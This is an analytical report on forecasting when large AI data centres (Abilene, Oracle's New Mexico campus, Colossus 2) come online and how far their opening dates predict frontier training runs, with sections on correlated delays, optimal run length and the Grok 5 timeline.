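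The New Carlisle date is also an estimate. According to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, some generators still looked incomplete in images from 9 February. Epoch AI estimated the date as 23 March, based on how long earlier buildings had taken. The site was probably late, but the table's figure of two months could easily be wrong by several weeks.

The outside evidence is firmer for Abilene, where Oracle told investors on 10 September that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 megawatts. Multiplying by 1.4 gives about 865 megawatts of facility power, so the site was still short of a gigawatt almost six weeks after the end of July.

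Epoch AI's forecasts for Abilene improved as evidence came in. On 17 April 2026 it reported that the site was already operating at 0.6 gigawatts of facility power. Five days later, an Oracle post implied that only half of that was running. Epoch AI corrected its estimate the same day and moved its forecast completion date from July to November. Oracle's figures from September rule out July and are consistent with November.

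Some of the November 2025 forecasts were good. Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to be the most powerful AI data centre of 2026, with 1.4 million H100-equivalents. By late November 2026, Epoch AI ranked it first, with about 1.5 million. Epoch AI also expected the first phase of Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin to start operating in March 2026, and later dated the start to 16 April.

Colossus 2 also allows a direct comparison between a project model and a developer's claim. On 17 January 2026 Elon Musk, whose company xAI (now SpaceXAI) was building the site, announced it was operational. He called it the world's first gigawatt training cluster and said it would grow to 1.5 gigawatts in April.

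Epoch AI replied within days that satellite images of xAI's Colossus 2 showed only about 350 megawatts of cooling, too little to run the advertised 550,000 chips at full power, even in winter. It expected the site to reach a gigawatt in May (reported in 3DTested, *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*, 2026).

The company's own figures later supported Epoch AI. SpaceX's filing for its stock market listing describes a first cluster with about 210 megawatts of computing power, a second with 220, and an expansion of more than 400. Epoch AI matched these stages to images and dated them to October 2025, April 2026 and June 2026. By that account, capacity reached a gigawatt up to five months after Musk's announcement.

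Epoch AI's November forecast missed by up to four months, and its January forecast by about two weeks at most. In November, Epoch AI had relied on xAI's own projection of a 12-month construction period, but by January it could count the cooling units.

### Oracle's campus in New Mexico

The widest disagreement about a single site concerns the New Mexico campus that Oracle is leasing to run computers for OpenAI, also known as Project Jupiter. It is planned for 1,750 megawatts of IT power, about twice the size of Abilene. Forecasts and official statements put its opening in 2027, 2028 or 2029, but they don't all refer to the same milestone:

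| Who gave the date | Date | Milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle, June 2026 | First half of 2027 | First delivery to the customer |
| Cleanview | Mid-2027 at the earliest | First buildings online |
| Oracle's notice to its landlord, September 2026 | 2028 | "Launch" |
| Epoch AI | 31 December 2028 | Completion of the whole site |
| SemiAnalysis, June 2026 | 2029 | First power |

Oracle's date from June and Epoch AI's date are compatible, because the first building could open in 2027 and the last at the end of 2028. Epoch AI's date conflicts with SemiAnalysis's, although the two are closer together, because a campus can't be complete in December 2028 if it first gets power in 2029.

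The gap between a site's first power and its completion is probably more than a year. Epoch AI estimates that about 13 months passed at Abilene between the opening of the first building and the last. If New Mexico gets its first power in early 2029 and takes as long, it will be complete in 2030.

Cleanview's *Stargate Project Jupiter* compares the New Mexico site with Abilene, where the first building shell took six months. After seven months, the builders in New Mexico had reached only the foundations, so Cleanview concluded that the first buildings were unlikely to open before mid-2027.

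Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* bases its estimate of the opening date on a stormwater permit that gives 31 December 2027 as the end of drainage work. Epoch AI added a year to be conservative, given the state of the site. This method is much rougher than the one it uses for a building with a finished roof, and a drainage permit contains no information about when the electricity will arrive.

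SemiAnalysis estimated when the campus would have electricity. The campus will be off the grid and run on natural-gas fuel cells, so it needs an air permit and a pipeline. Under the pipeline contract, gas was due by 15 August 2026. Knuhtsen and colleagues judged that date impossible once federal regulators had opened a full review, and the company building the pipeline said in sworn filings that it had no viable alternative route.

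The pipeline's planned date has since moved to February 2027, after the state twice refused its route (Stan, 2026, *Pipeline for $165 Billion Oracle Data Center Delayed to Next Year*). If the gas arrives then, SemiAnalysis's forecast of 2029 could be too pessimistic. But the pipeline has already missed one date, and the campus cannot use the gas without permission to run the fuel cells.

In April Oracle told the *Financial Times* that every data centre it was developing for OpenAI was on time. By September it was preparing for a delay at a campus in New Mexico and had sent the developer a force majeure notice, which invokes a clause protecting a company that cannot meet a contract because of events outside its control. Free Press Journal's *Oracle Invokes Force Majeure On Massive New Mexico AI Data Center Project* reports that Oracle wanted protection from rent payments if the campus missed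 its planned 2028 launch, and that it was not leaving the project.

That 2028 date may mean Oracle had given up on delivering anything in the first half of 2027. Or it may refer to the opening of the whole campus, in which case the two dates don't conflict. Investors would need to know which milestone the contract uses to tell whether Oracle's forecast slipped.

New Mexico's Supreme Court paused the air permit proceedings in August and let them resume in September, according to Asianet Newsable's *ORCL Stock Slides To Early August Levels*. The official due to run the hearing withdrew from the case. In October the developers changed the design of the fuel cell plant to cut its permitted emissions by about 35%, which gave the state more to review.

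The power plant's developer gave up its right to a decision on its air permit by 23 November to avoid a refusal that could have forced it to start again, according to Ashraf, in *OpenAI-Linked Oracle Data Center Reportedly Faces Fresh Power Permit Delay*. Without the permit, construction can continue on the data centre buildings but not on their power supply.

On 3 November the state environment department and the developer asked to cancel the public hearing planned for 7 December. KRWG's *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter* (2026) reports that the buildings already standing have no power and that the department can't estimate how long its review will take. Oracle now looks very unlikely to deliver capacity in the first half of 2027, because it would first need a hearing, a permit, a finished pipeline and a working power plant.

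The date could still be either 2028 or 2029, and it may depend on politics. The governor-elect, Deb Haaland, plans to pause large data centre development on her first day in office. The pause might not apply to a campus already under construction, but she will also choose who leads the department that decides on its air permit.

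## Whether the ranges allow for shocks that hit many projects at once

A forecaster can have a good range for when each of 100 data centres will open and still have a bad range for how many will open on time. If each site runs late for its own reasons, such as a flooded trench, bad luck at some sites offsets good luck at others, and the total is fairly easy to predict. But if all 100 are waiting for the same electrical transformers, many could be late together, which makes the total harder to predict.

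### Correlated delays

Suppose each of n projects has a probability p of being late, and r is the correlation between any two of them. The variance of the share that turns out late is

p(1 − p) × [r + (1 − r) / n]

and its square root is the standard deviation, the typical distance of the late share from its average. If p is 0.4, a correlation of 0.2 means that when one project is late, the chance that another is also late rises from 40% to 52%. That modest connection makes the total much harder to predict:

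| Correlation | Standard deviation, 10 projects | 100 projects | 1,000 projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 points | 5 points | 2 points |
| 0.05 | 19 points | 12 points | 11 points |
| 0.2 | 26 points | 22 points | 22 points |

For 100 independent projects, an 80% range for the share that are late runs from about 34% to 46%. With a correlation of 0.2 between projects, the range runs from about 11% to 69%. Adding projects barely narrows this wider range, because a larger n shrinks only the second term in the brackets.

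Good and bad years can produce a correlation of 0.2. Suppose half of all years are good and half are bad, and each project has an 18% chance of being late in a good year and a 62% chance in a bad one. The average chance is still 40%. But out of 100 projects, about 18 will be late in a good year and about 62 in a bad one, so a forecaster who always predicts 34 to 46 late projects will be wrong almost every year.

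Correlation also weakens the evidence from past forecasts. All 168 projects in SynMax's test faced the same ten months of market conditions. At a correlation of 0.2, they provide about as much evidence as five independent projects. The chance that all five of Epoch AI's gigawatt sites would open after their median dates is one in 32 if the sites are independent, but about one in ten if good and bad years produce a correlation of 0.2.

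A simulation can allow for shared shocks by first drawing the condition of the whole market, applying it to every site, and then drawing the factors specific to each site. Choosing r is difficult because forecasters have to estimate it from how much the late share varies between years, and the AI building boom has lasted only a few years.

The published ranges for 2026 seem to allow for very little correlation between projects. If Sightline's forecast that 30% to 50% of 140 projects would be late was meant as an 80% range, it implies a correlation of only about 0.02.

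SynMax's *2026 Won't Deliver 21 GW of Data Centers. It Will Deliver 14–16* (July 2026) similarly treats projects as independent. It rejects a common forecast of 21 gigawatts for the United States, partly because several gigawatts would have to come online before their median dates, which it calls statistically unlikely. The chance that at least 15 of 20 independent projects beat their medians is indeed only 2%, but with a correlation of 0.2 between projects it can be as high as 25%, because a good year speeds them all up.

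SynMax also wrote that it had consistently forecast 14 to 16 gigawatts since January. But in April it put the likely total for 2026 at around 10 gigawatts. Either the forecast rose by about half in three months or the two figures count different things.

SynMax's *You Asked for Our Recipe. Here It Is* acknowledges a real chance of a supply-chain disruption in any given year but does not estimate how much capacity one would delay.

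### Shared causes of delay in 2026

If the wait for equipment changes, every schedule that assumed the old wait becomes wrong in the same direction. *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) cites a survey by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie in which large power transformers took an average of 128 weeks to arrive. A forecaster who knows about this wait can allow for it by adding 128 weeks to every schedule, as long as the wait stays the same.

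BIC Magazine's *Navigating the $150B power boom and reality gap* describes a wait of 128 weeks as a huge increase from the 24 to 30 months that were normal before 2020. But 128 weeks is about 29 months, so by these figures the wait has hardly changed. The wait for the largest gas turbines is a clearer problem, at five to seven years.

A lack of one small part can cause a wider shortage. Knuhtsen and colleagues report waits of three to five years for one company's bushings, and manufacturers can't deliver a large electrical transformer without bushings. Trouble at that company could delay rival developers across the country.

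Chips have a similar weak point. SynMax considers advanced packaging, the step that joins an AI chip to its memory, the main limit on new capacity in 2026. At a packaging plant that the chipmaker TSMC is building in Taiwan, it took 18 months to get from land clearing to the first structures, partly because of an archaeological delay. A delay like this could make an American data centre open late, and a model that uses data only from the American site would not predict it.

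Skilled workers are also scarce. According to InfoCom's *Οι καθυστερήσεις στα έργα data center απειλούν την ανάπτυξη της AI* (2026), which summarises a *Financial Times* investigation, construction executives blamed slow progress at OpenAI-linked sites on a lack of workers, especially electricians and pipe fitters. The shortage has raised labour costs by up to 30%.

But scarcity can also make delays less correlated. If a region has a fixed number of electricians, a developer who pays more can finish on time by drawing them away from a neighbour, who then finishes late. Such competition makes each site harder to forecast but the total across sites easier. Similarly, Knuhtsen and colleagues point out that if a developer cancels an equipment order, the manufacturer gives its place in the queue to the next buyer. By contrast, unexpected changes in the total supply of workers or equipment push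 all the projects in the same direction.

Getting a grid connection takes longer than constructing most buildings. BIC Magazine gives a median wait of 46 months in the Texas queue and nearly 100 months in California. Knuhtsen and colleagues report waits of 7 to 10 years in several metropolitan areas. Andreas Schierenbeck, chief executive of the equipment maker Hitachi Energy, told Mint that a data centre takes one to three years to build, while the power plants and lines to supply it can take about a decade (*Power equipment makers struggle to keep pace with India's data centre boom*).

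There is more dispute about whether permits and local opposition can disrupt many projects at once. ABI Research's *2026 U.S. Midterm Elections to Slow New Data Center Construction* (2026) counts more than 500 counties and municipalities that restricted or banned data centres in 2026. Knuhtsen and colleagues reply that such bans mostly affect places where nobody was close to building. The four Indiana counties they name had no data centres, and Maine, where the governor vetoed a statewide ban, had less than 5 megawatts planned.

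That reply works for openings in 2026, since most of those buildings already had permits. It works less well for later years, because a developer who planned to start in 2027 may have to find another county. A state or federal rule, unlike a county ban, would also affect many sites at once.

Financing is the newest source of shocks that hit many projects at once. On 5 November 2026, companies in the Nasdaq 100 share index lost $2.5 trillion in market value. Reuters' *Banks, investors grow wary of AI debt, spooked by market selloff* (2026) reports that some banks that had been lining up to fund AI deals a few weeks earlier were reluctant to finance more, even with guarantees from the biggest technology companies. The best-rated data centre bonds yielded less than 5% at the start of the year and about 7% by November, according to Infobae's *Bancos e inversores frenan los préstamos para centros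 de datos de IA* (2026). At least 18 riskier financings yielded 10% or more.

Tighter lending doesn't affect every builder equally. Korea JoongAng Daily's *AI bubble fears push lenders that bankrolled boom to pull back* reports that sales of US securities backed by data centres were 19.9% lower over three months than in the same period a year earlier. Yet the giant cloud companies had already sold $296 billion of bonds in 2026, more than Goldman Sachs had expected for the whole year. A forecaster should therefore assume a higher correlation among projects that developers borrow against individually than among those that Google or Amazon finances directly.

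Delays can also spread through lenders. Infobae reports that investors were already worried about contracts that let tenants leave, and that Oracle's notice about its New Mexico campus worried them more. A pipeline dispute in one state can therefore raise borrowing costs for a site in another.

No test of the project models has covered this shock. A developer who can't borrow in November 2026 may not start a building that would have opened in 2028, so the effect on openings will take a year or more to appear.

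### When past build times give dates that are too late

Shared changes can also speed projects up. xAI says it built Colossus 1, its first large data centre in Memphis, in 122 days in 2024. Only 10% of the large US projects that Brandsaas and colleagues studied took 10 months or less from the start of construction. A forecaster using that record would have given a four-month build almost no chance.

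The comparison is misleading, though, because xAI installed its computers in an existing building, which Knuhtsen and colleagues use as an example of a warehouse retrofit. It is fairer to count from when the roof is finished. Epoch AI allows 150 days from then to first operation, so xAI's 122 days is only four weeks faster.

The five-month speed-up that SynMax found in 2025 is harder to dismiss because it covers 138 projects, and the earliest online dates moved by as much as the median. SynMax credits standard designs, temporary structures like Meta's tents, and developers' closer control of their supply chains. Because the typical build sped up, averaging a model's forecasts over more sites would not have removed the error.

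Two features of the sample could exaggerate the change. It appears to consist of projects that opened in 2025, which would leave out slow ones still under construction. Very large campuses also made up 94% of it, and they may not resemble later projects. *The AI giants are facing a severe case of financial indigestion* (Bryant, 2026) cites a BloombergNEF estimate that companies building their first data centre account for almost half of planned US capacity. Those companies may build more slowly than experienced ones.

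On-site power is another reason that past waiting times for grid connections can mislead forecasters. A forecaster who assumed that every campus needs a grid connection would predict many openings years too late. Epoch AI found that developers plan to avoid the queue by using on-site gas plants at three or more of the seven Stargate sites, which will all serve OpenAI. Developers accept higher costs to start earlier. The insurance broker Howden expects on-site generation to supply about a quarter of the power for the largest US data centres by 2030, BIC Magazine reports.

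A project that leaves the grid avoids one shared risk but faces others. *Supply Chain Vulnerabilities May Worsen Critical Electrical Equipment Bottlenecks*, a report from the research organisation RAND, finds that off-grid projects need many of the same scarce components as grid-connected ones. In RAND's scenarios, disrupted supplies of components for grid power plants cut 7% to 31% of the capacity available by 2030. The scenarios are illustrative, and RAND doesn't give their probabilities. On-site plants also need fuel and air permits, which held up both the Vineland and New Mexico projects. If most developers switch to gas, a change in air pollution rules could delay more projects at once than any grid queue did.

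### Plans that react to delays

Developers, tenants and lenders change their plans when they expect a delay, so a forecast can affect whether it comes true. A warning of a transformer shortage may lead developers to order early and avoid it. Global Data Center Hub reports that Chevron ordered seven large gas turbines about two years before it signed the contract to supply Microsoft with their electricity. A warning that a particular site will be late can help cause the delay if lenders believe it and withhold the money the builder needs to catch up.

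Contracts can turn a short delay into a long one. Infobae reports that a hedge fund told Bloomberg it had refused to finance a data centre because the tenant could leave if the project ran more than three months late. Bryant describes a similar term in the British company Nscale's $44.6 billion contract to supply computing power to Anthropic. If Nscale misses its delivery dates, Anthropic may be entitled to end the contract without liability.

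Suppose a site has a 30% chance of being more than three months late, and that half of the tenants in that position would leave. The site then has a 15% chance of losing its tenant. If finding another takes a year, the late end of the site's forecast range moves much further than its median. This is another source of the fat tail seen in past overruns, and a model that adds up construction stages won't include it.

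Abilene shows that another company can also step in quickly. OpenAI and Oracle had planned to expand the campus from 1.2 to 2.1 gigawatts. In early March 2026, Bloomberg's *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center* (2026) reported that they had dropped the expansion after long negotiations over financing and OpenAI's changing needs. Meta considered leasing the land, and Nvidia helped arrange Meta's talks with the developer, Crusoe.

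WTOP News' *Microsoft takes over a Texas AI data center expansion* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it chose to put the extra capacity elsewhere. Oracle called claims of delays at Abilene inaccurate, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft snaps up Texas data center that Oracle and OpenAI left behind*. On 27 March Crusoe (2026) announced that it would build a 900-megawatt campus for Microsoft on the freed land, with two buildings and its own power plant. Workers were already clearing the land, and Crusoe expected the first building to have power in mid-2027.

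That date is plausible because it is about 15 months after the announcement, and Abilene's first phase opened 15 months after construction started, according to Cleanview.

A forecast that the Abilene site would grow to 2.1 gigawatts can still come true, but a forecast that OpenAI would have all of that capacity became wrong when Microsoft signed for the expansion. Satellite images of the cleared land would look the same whichever company was going to use it, so tracking construction is better evidence about how much computing capacity will exist than about which lab will have it.

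Some sites do not find a new tenant within three weeks. In June, Crusoe paused construction of a 1.8-gigawatt campus in Cheyenne, Wyoming, at its customer's request, according to ServerNews' *Crusoe набрала контрактов почти на 5 ГВт ИИ ЦОД* (2026). A model based on Crusoe's building speed could not have predicted the pause.

A tenant with many sites can delay several of them with one decision. MEED's *Big Tech struggles to deliver data centre promises* (2026) reports that in December 2025 Oracle delayed several of its data centres for OpenAI from 2027 to 2028. Anyone forecasting those sites separately would have got several dates wrong for the same reason.

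### How far ahead frequent updates help

SemiAnalysis has a good answer to much of this. Knuhtsen and colleagues say they review every site dozens of times a year, so they can quickly change its forecast date when a tenant leaves or a permit stalls.

Updating a forecast helps people who can wait for the next version, but it doesn't help a lab that has to sign a lease today for a building due in 2029. Tests of accuracy should also compare forecasts made the same length of time before each event, such as 12 months, because the last forecast before an opening will nearly always be close to the actual date.

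The ranges are easiest to defend for individual buildings due within about a year. Axios reports typical build times of 12 to 18 months, so crews should already be working on most of these buildings. Much of the equipment has arrived or has a delivery date, and the developer has usually arranged financing. A new transformer shortage or a rise in interest rates would therefore disrupt these projects less than it would have a year earlier.

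SemiAnalysis reports small revisions to its end-of-2026 forecast between about 12 and 6 months before that date. It made them before the autumn's financing trouble.

Even ten months may be too far ahead to forecast total capacity from a list of sites, because much of the capacity that opened by June 2026 was missing from SynMax's September list.

Updating a forecast protects less against shared shocks when the forecast looks one to three years ahead. SynMax regards this period as the limit of its near-term knowledge, but many of the buildings still need permits, loans or tenants. Even the amount under construction is uncertain. ABI Research puts it at 70 gigawatts in the United States and expects most of that to go ahead. It sees the greatest risk in another 276 gigawatts still in planning. SynMax had counted just under 35 gigawatts of projects that had cleared land since April 2025. The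 counts may differ because ABI Research counts whole campuses or includes older projects. A project model is still useful for comparing sites over this period, but a range for the total needs an explicit allowance for a bad year that affects many projects at once.

Little construction is visible for projects more than three years away. SynMax forecasts delays for these projects at a rate similar to those it has seen recently, which assumes that future shortages and interest rates will resemble today's. The companies behind many of these projects have not committed to building them. MEED reports that 526 of the 583 projects announced in 2025 had not reached construction by June 2026, and the research firm GlobalData rated only 31 of those as highly likely to go ahead. *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs predicts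 only 50% to 60% of planned capacity will come online. For projects this far in the future, weekly satellite images add almost nothing to a forecast based on how often similar plans were completed.

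## Whether a working data centre tells when a training run starts and ends

A forecaster who predicts the exact opening date of the world's largest AI data centre could still be wrong to expect a lab to start a record training run there within a few months.

The cost of idle chips is the best reason to expect training to start soon after a data centre is working. Constantin (2026) reports in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* that SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026, rents its older Memphis data centre, Colossus 1, to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. At that price, each idle day would waste about $41 million.

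Capacity also limits how large a run can be. If the chips achieve 40% of their peak speed, a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would need about 290 days to perform 10²⁷ FLOP. A cluster of 1.5 million, Epoch AI's latest figure for Colossus 2, would need about 19 days. A lab that has only the smaller cluster has a good reason to wait for the larger one.

Colossus 1 seems to fit this pattern. xAI built it in 2024, and Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design couldn't be used* describes it as the original cluster for Grok models. The record-setting Grok-3 followed in February 2025.

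But the same arithmetic suggests that the pattern may be weakening. If a site can perform 10²⁷ FLOP in 19 days, its owner could fit such a run into almost any month of the year, so the opening date gives little information about which month that will be.

### How long a run should last

A forecaster who knows when a training run starts still has to estimate how long it will take. In *The longest training run*, Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) derived an optimal length for a lab that wants the best model it can get by a deadline. The lab commits to the chips and training methods available when the run starts, so waiting gives it better ones but less time to use them.

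Suppose chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate g. The useful computation the lab gets by the deadline is proportional to

e^(gS) × (T − S)

The first factor is the quality of the chips and methods at the start, and the second is the length of the run. Waiting a little longer raises the first factor at a proportional rate of g and lowers the second at a rate of 1/(T − S). The lab should start when these two rates are equal, so the best length is

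T − S = 1/g

Epoch AI later updated the inputs, estimating that each year training methods become three times as efficient and chips deliver 1.35 times as much computation per dollar. Taking natural logarithms of these factors gives continuous yearly rates of 1.10 and 0.30, which add up to 1.40. One divided by 1.40 is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months.

The best length for a training run depends heavily on how fast methods improve, which Sevilla and colleagues call their biggest uncertainty. They originally used a measurement from image recognition, where methods became 44 times as efficient over seven years, or about 1.7 times as efficient each year. That figure and their own estimate for chips give a best length of almost 15 months. Epoch AI's updated estimate has a 90% range of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

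If a lab's budget rises every year and it has to buy all its chips before a training run starts, it has another reason to wait, and the best run length in the original calculation falls to 6.5 months. A lab that can add chips during the run doesn't need to wait for a bigger budget. Sevilla and colleagues added this case in May 2026 and got a best length of 10.2 months. Epoch AI leaves budgets out of its main estimate because it thinks labs can add chips partway through, with some engineering effort.

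Renting changes the answer more, because a lab that can rent as many chips as it likes should wait until shortly before the deadline and then train briefly on a huge number of them. In practice, the supply of chips to rent is limited and a training run can't use unlimited chips efficiently, but being able to rent still favours shorter runs.

Even a lab that followed the model exactly would have little reason to aim for a precise length. With g at 1.40, the useful computation from runs of different lengths compares like this:

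| Length of run | Useful computation, as a share of the best possible |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 67% |
| 6 months | 94% |
| 8.6 months | 100% |
| 12 months | 94% |
| 18 months | 70% |

A lab that trains for six months and one that trains for a year each lose only 6%. Almost any practical concern, such as a rival's launch or a shortage of chips for customers, could outweigh that loss. The model is therefore more useful for setting an upper limit on how long a run will last than for forecasting its length. It gives good reason to doubt that a run will last two years, but hardly any to expect nine months instead of six.

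### How long runs have lasted

Actual runs have been shorter than the model's best length, but they are getting longer. Epoch AI found that training time grew by a factor of about 1.4 each year (90% range 1.3 to 1.5) across 38 language models released since 2020, each among the five largest by computation when it came out. If the trend continues, training time will reach 8.6 months in about May 2027. The same trend puts a typical frontier run at about 4.4 months in May 2025 and 7.5 months in December 2026.

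Epoch AI's 90% range for the crossing date runs from August 2025 to September 2029, which is too wide to be useful for choosing a month.

A student whom Epoch AI staff mentored in 2023 tested whether labs choose run lengths as the model assumes. *Empirical Evidence Against “The Longest Training Run”* examined 95 past runs. The longest took six months, which is consistent with most versions of the model, but the evidence about how labs made their decisions was much less favourable to it.

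The chips labs used had been on the market for about two and a half years on average, and delivered roughly half as much computation per dollar as the best available. This is evidence against labs having delayed their runs to get better chips. Shorter runs also didn't tend to use better chips than longer runs from the same year, although the trade-off implies that they would. Members of EleutherAI, a group that trains open models, told the student that researchers don't plan around chip progress because they find it too hard to predict. They also claimed that OpenAI lengthened GPT-4's training by changing hardware partway through.

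The student identified two reasons for the failure. New chips arrive every year or two, so delaying a run by a month usually gains nothing. The model also counts the chips' whole price against a single run, although a lab keeps them afterwards and can use them for something else.

Sevilla and colleagues had anticipated part of this criticism. They argued that labs don't have to plan this way, because in any quarter the largest model will come from the lab whose run happened to be closest to the best length. That competition is weak if a run can be several months off the best length and still achieve 94% of the best result. The student's evidence is also limited because it includes many small runs that nobody would bother to optimise, although the results were much the same for the longer and larger ones.

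The student suggested six months as a rough upper limit for runs before 2030. Epoch AI's trend implies that typical frontier runs passed six months in about April 2026. Outsiders can't easily tell which is right, because labs publish little about their recent runs.

The lengths of past training runs are a better starting point for a forecaster than the formula, because they form a reference class, even if it is small and out of date. But they apply only after a run has started, and a data centre's opening is poor evidence that a run has begun.

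### Sites with several users and runs with several sites

When SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic in May 2026, the site had more than 220,000 chips and 300 megawatts of capacity. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic planned to use it mainly to relax the usage limits on its Claude models. The chips would be busy, as the argument from idle chips predicts, but they would mostly be answering customers' questions instead of training a new model.

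SpaceX rented the site out partly because a plan for a much larger training cluster had failed. According to Bug's *SpaceX iznajmio Anthropicu cijeli Colossus 1*, which summarises a Bloomberg report, the company had planned to join three campuses into one cluster for its most advanced models. The other two were more than ten miles from Colossus 1. Chips in a training run have to keep exchanging results, and the distance and outdated network equipment slowed that exchange. Colossus 1 also mixed several generations of chips, so the newer ones had to wait for the older ones.

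Bug also cites a report by The Information that the chips in Colossus were achieving only about 11% of their peak computing speed, compared with 40% at rival labs. At 11%, the 10²⁷ FLOP run on Colossus 2 would take about 70 days instead of about 19. A forecaster who knew the number of chips but assumed the usual efficiency would predict a finish date more than seven weeks too early.

Training across several sites also weakens the claim that one building limits the size of a run. If a lab solves the network problems, it can start a record run before any single site is large enough for it. The largest building's opening date would then come too late to predict the start.

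Colossus 2 seemed a more reliable guide because Tom's Hardware described it in May as SpaceX's site for training frontier models, but by October that description was only partly true. Anthropic's stock market listing papers showed that it had signed and amended several agreements with SpaceXAI since May. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026) values these agreements at up to $120.5 billion. 凤凰网's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026) reports that they covered about 325,000 Nvidia chips, and that Colossus 2 was supplying Anthropic while it trained Grok 5.

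Contracts can give a forecaster dates that images can't. According to *Крупнейший в мире суперкомпьютер Colossus 2 Илона Маска будет обслуживать Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic expected to have all the promised capacity by December 2026. The initial terms end in January and March 2027, after which either company can leave with 90 days' notice. If neither can give notice before the terms end, the earliest SpaceXAI could get the chips back for its own training is about April and June 2027.

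Satellites and thermal cameras would probably not detect the change, because the chips would give off heat either way.

One company can also divide a site among many runs. On 8 April 2026, Elon Musk announced that Colossus 2 was training seven models at once, according to 凤凰网. A forecast that assumed a single run was using the whole site would have overestimated how many chips that run had and probably predicted too early a finish date.

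### Grok 5

Grok 5 is the best-documented test of whether a new cluster predicts a record training run, because Musk often announces dates that other labs keep secret.

On 7 August 2025, Musk promised that Grok 5 would be out before the end of the year (IBTimes UK, *Grok 5 Leak Reveals an AI So Large*, 2026). In mid-November he told an investment conference that the model was already in training and xAI was aiming to release it in the first quarter of 2026. He said it would have 6 trillion parameters, or weights, twice as many as Grok 4.

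On 6 January 2026 xAI repeated that Grok 5 was in training (LatestLY, *Grok 5 Release in 2026*, 2026). In March, Musk wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations. By then nine of its twelve founders had left, according to Futurism's *Elon Musk Says He's Epically Screwed Up at xAI*.

On 8 April, Musk listed seven models, including one with 6 trillion parameters and another with 10 trillion. He didn't say which of them would become Grok 5.

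On 28 May he said that SpaceX had nearly finished the first version of its own training software and confirmed that Grok 5 would use it (IBTimes Australia's *SpaceX Develops Custom AI Training Stack in C for Massive Compute Cluster*). In June the Swedish news service Omni pointed out in *Glömda frågan vid hajpen* that no outsider knew when the model would arrive.

In August Musk added to the plan, saying he hoped Grok 5 would take in all of SpaceX's engineering data within the year, according to *SpaceX首次财报电话会议万字实录*, a record of SpaceX's earnings call by 瓦砾村夫 (2026). IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026) reports that on 10 November he predicted Grok 5 would surpass Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 within "2 or 3 months". Grok 5 was still unreleased in early December.

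Each release date Musk gave for Grok 5 was at most five months away. In August 2025 he promised it in just under five months, but sixteen months after that promise the model had not appeared. The wait was already more than three times as long as planned. Among IT projects that run at least 8% late, only about one in 13 overruns by that much, according to the power law that Flyvbjerg and colleagues fitted to IT schedules.

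Construction delays can explain only a small part of this. The first stage of Colossus 2 was working by October 2025, and the later stages were at most a few months late. A forecaster who predicted every stage of construction correctly would still have had no way to predict that the company would rebuild its software and team.

SpaceXAI did train other models in the meantime. NDTV Profit's *Elon Musk Unveils Grok 4.5 Private Beta, Claims AI Rivals Claude Opus* (2026) reports that it finished a model with 1.5 trillion parameters in late May, which became the basis of Grok 4.5. Musk said Grok 4.7 has 2.1 trillion parameters, according to The Standard's *SpaceXAI to launch Grok 4.7 model in 10 days to outpace rivals*, and Grok 4.8 has 2.5 trillion. All three are smaller than Grok 4, which had about 3 trillion, so the new site did not lead directly to a larger released model. The three may still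 have used more computation than Grok 4, because a lab can train a smaller model on more data.

Whether the inference failed therefore depends on its wording, because SpaceXAI finished a substantial training run within a year of opening Colossus 2 but did not finish Grok 5 in that time. Nobody outside the company can tell whether any of the runs set a record, because SpaceXAI has not disclosed how much computation they used.

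This is one model from a company whose chief executive is known for setting optimistic dates, so it can't show how often other labs' plans slip. But it shows that a cluster can be running for more than a year before its owner delivers the promised model.

### When a run starts and ends

Grok 5's training has no clear start date. In November 2025 Musk said it was in training, but in May 2026 he expected it to use software that was not yet finished. Either SpaceXAI moved a run from the old software to the new one, or last winter's runs will not produce the released model, in which case the start he announced was not the start of that model's training.

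The software rewrite took about six to eight months, according to 凤凰网. In November 2026 Musk wrote that replacing the software used for later training and running the models "took some extra time" (The News International's *Elon Musk announces Grok 4.8 featuring a full C++ stack rewrite*). A forecaster could not have predicted that extra time from images of a roof or a cooling unit.

Ordinary faults interrupt runs too. Meta's engineers could not keep a cluster of 128 machines training the language model OPT for more than a day or two at a time, according to the logbook cited by Sevilla and colleagues. Labs save copies of the weights during a run, so they can usually resume after a crash, but a serious error can force them to throw away a half-finished run.

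A forecaster has to specify how to count such a restart. Suppose a lab starts training on 1 March, finds a fault and discards the work on 1 June, starts again on 15 June, and finishes on 15 October. The successful run lasted four months, but the whole effort lasted seven and a half. If a reference class mixes these two measurements, the range it gives will be wrong for both.

The end of a training run is just as hard to date. Musk announced in late May that the 1.5-trillion-parameter model had finished training, but it was then trained further on data from the coding company Cursor to produce Grok 4.5. At the end of June, it was still improving through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results.

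SpaceXAI then repeated some of these steps for Grok 4.6, which had a longer supplementary run than Grok 4.5, followed by more tuning (SpaceXAI, *Introducing Grok 4.6*, 2026). Grok 4.7 started from a new, larger base model and also had a longer period of reinforcement learning (SpaceXAI, *Introducing Grok 4.7*, 2026). Someone counting releases would see two new models in August and September, but only Grok 4.7 had a new base.

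Reasonable end dates for a training run can be months apart, as with Grok 4.8. In September, TecnoAndroid's *Grok 4.9 sfida Fable 5, Musk frena sull’AI che scrive codice* reported Musk's announcement that pretraining was complete and reinforcement learning would follow. On 10 November, Musk again said that pretraining was complete and that the model was in reinforcement learning. He also mentioned a lot of work to clean up the data used for tuning. The run had ended by September if only pretraining counts, but it was still going two months later if all stages count.

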